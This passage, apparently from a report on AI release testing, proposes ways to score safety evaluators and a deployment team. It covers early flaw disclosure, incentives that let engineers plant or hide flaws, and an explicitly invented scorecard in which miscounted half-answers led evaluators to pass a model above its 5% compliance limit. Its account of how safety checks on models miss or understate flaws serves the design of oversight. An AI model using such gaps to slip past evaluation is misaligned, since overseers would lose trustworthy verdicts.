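With 500 requests, the stricter rule almost always stops the unsafe model but also fails the safe one nearly four times out of five. With 5,000 requests, it distinguishes the two well. A deployment team that dislikes the stricter rule therefore has good reason to pay for a larger test, which is better than arguing about half-answers afterwards. If the company chose between the rules after seeing 20 compliances, it could justify either verdict.

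### Measuring the deployment team

A scorecard for evaluators alone would leave out the deployment team, which knows the model best. The most useful measure for that team is probably the share of known flaws it disclosed before the evaluators found them. If it reported 20 of the 36 known flaws first, its early disclosure rate would be 56%. This measure rewards the team for continuing to search, even when it expects good evaluators to catch most problems.

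The company should weight disclosed flaws by severity and never count a disclosure against the engineer who makes it. If it paid a bonus for each disclosed flaw, engineers could leave easy flaws in the model in order to report them. The team could still raise its rate by making the evaluators' work harder, since flaws that the evaluators never find do not count against it. The company should therefore also record how many days of access the evaluators received, how long the team took to answer their questions, every test the team ran, including the failures, and any changes to the model after the test.

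### A scorecard for the 5% example

The following scorecard is a proposal based on this evidence, and no company is known to use it. All the results in the table are invented. In this example, the evaluators counted the eight half-answers as refusals, reported 22 compliances out of 500 (4.4%), and recommended release. The model's true rate is 6%.

| Measure | Result | What the board can conclude |
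|---|---|---|
| Seeded faults | Found 14 of 20 | The detection rate is 70%, and probably between 48% and 85%. |
| Clean copies | Flagged 2 of 10 | The false alarm rate is 20%, but could be anywhere from 6% to 51%. |
| Overlap with a second team | 36 flaws known, about 40 estimated | At least four flaws probably remain undiscovered. |
| Re-scored answers | 2 refusals out of 150 answers became compliances | Scaled up, the model complied about 29 times, which is over the limit. |
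| Fresh requests | 300 compliances out of 5,000 | The true rate is between 5.4% and 6.7%. |
| Forecasts | Average Brier score of 0.18 on 12 questions | The evaluators did better than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%. |
| Early disclosure by the deployment team | 20 of the 36 known flaws | The team finds and reports more than half of the known flaws itself. |

Under the analysis plan, any error in the model's favour leads to a full re-scoring. The second team then counts 30 compliances, tests with the fresh requests confirm the result, and the model fails.

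Suppose the evaluators receive a fixed $100,000 and up to $15,000 for accuracy, split equally among detection, forecasts and back-checks. Detection pays $5,000 × (detection rate − false alarm rate), which is $5,000 × (0.70 − 0.20) = $2,500. Forecasts pay $5,000 × (1 − 0.18) = $4,100. Back-checks pay nothing, because all eight scoring errors favoured release. The evaluators earn $106,600 in total, and would earn the same if the eight errors had wrongly failed a safe model. Luck could easily change the detection payment by $1,000 or more, which is one reason to keep the bonus small.

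The board should see every row, not just a total. These evaluators found most of the seeded faults and forecast fairly well, so an average might look acceptable even though their recommendation was wrong. A company that can run only one of these checks should probably start with re-scoring. One person could read 150 answers in about two days and would have a 94% chance of finding at least one of the eight errors.
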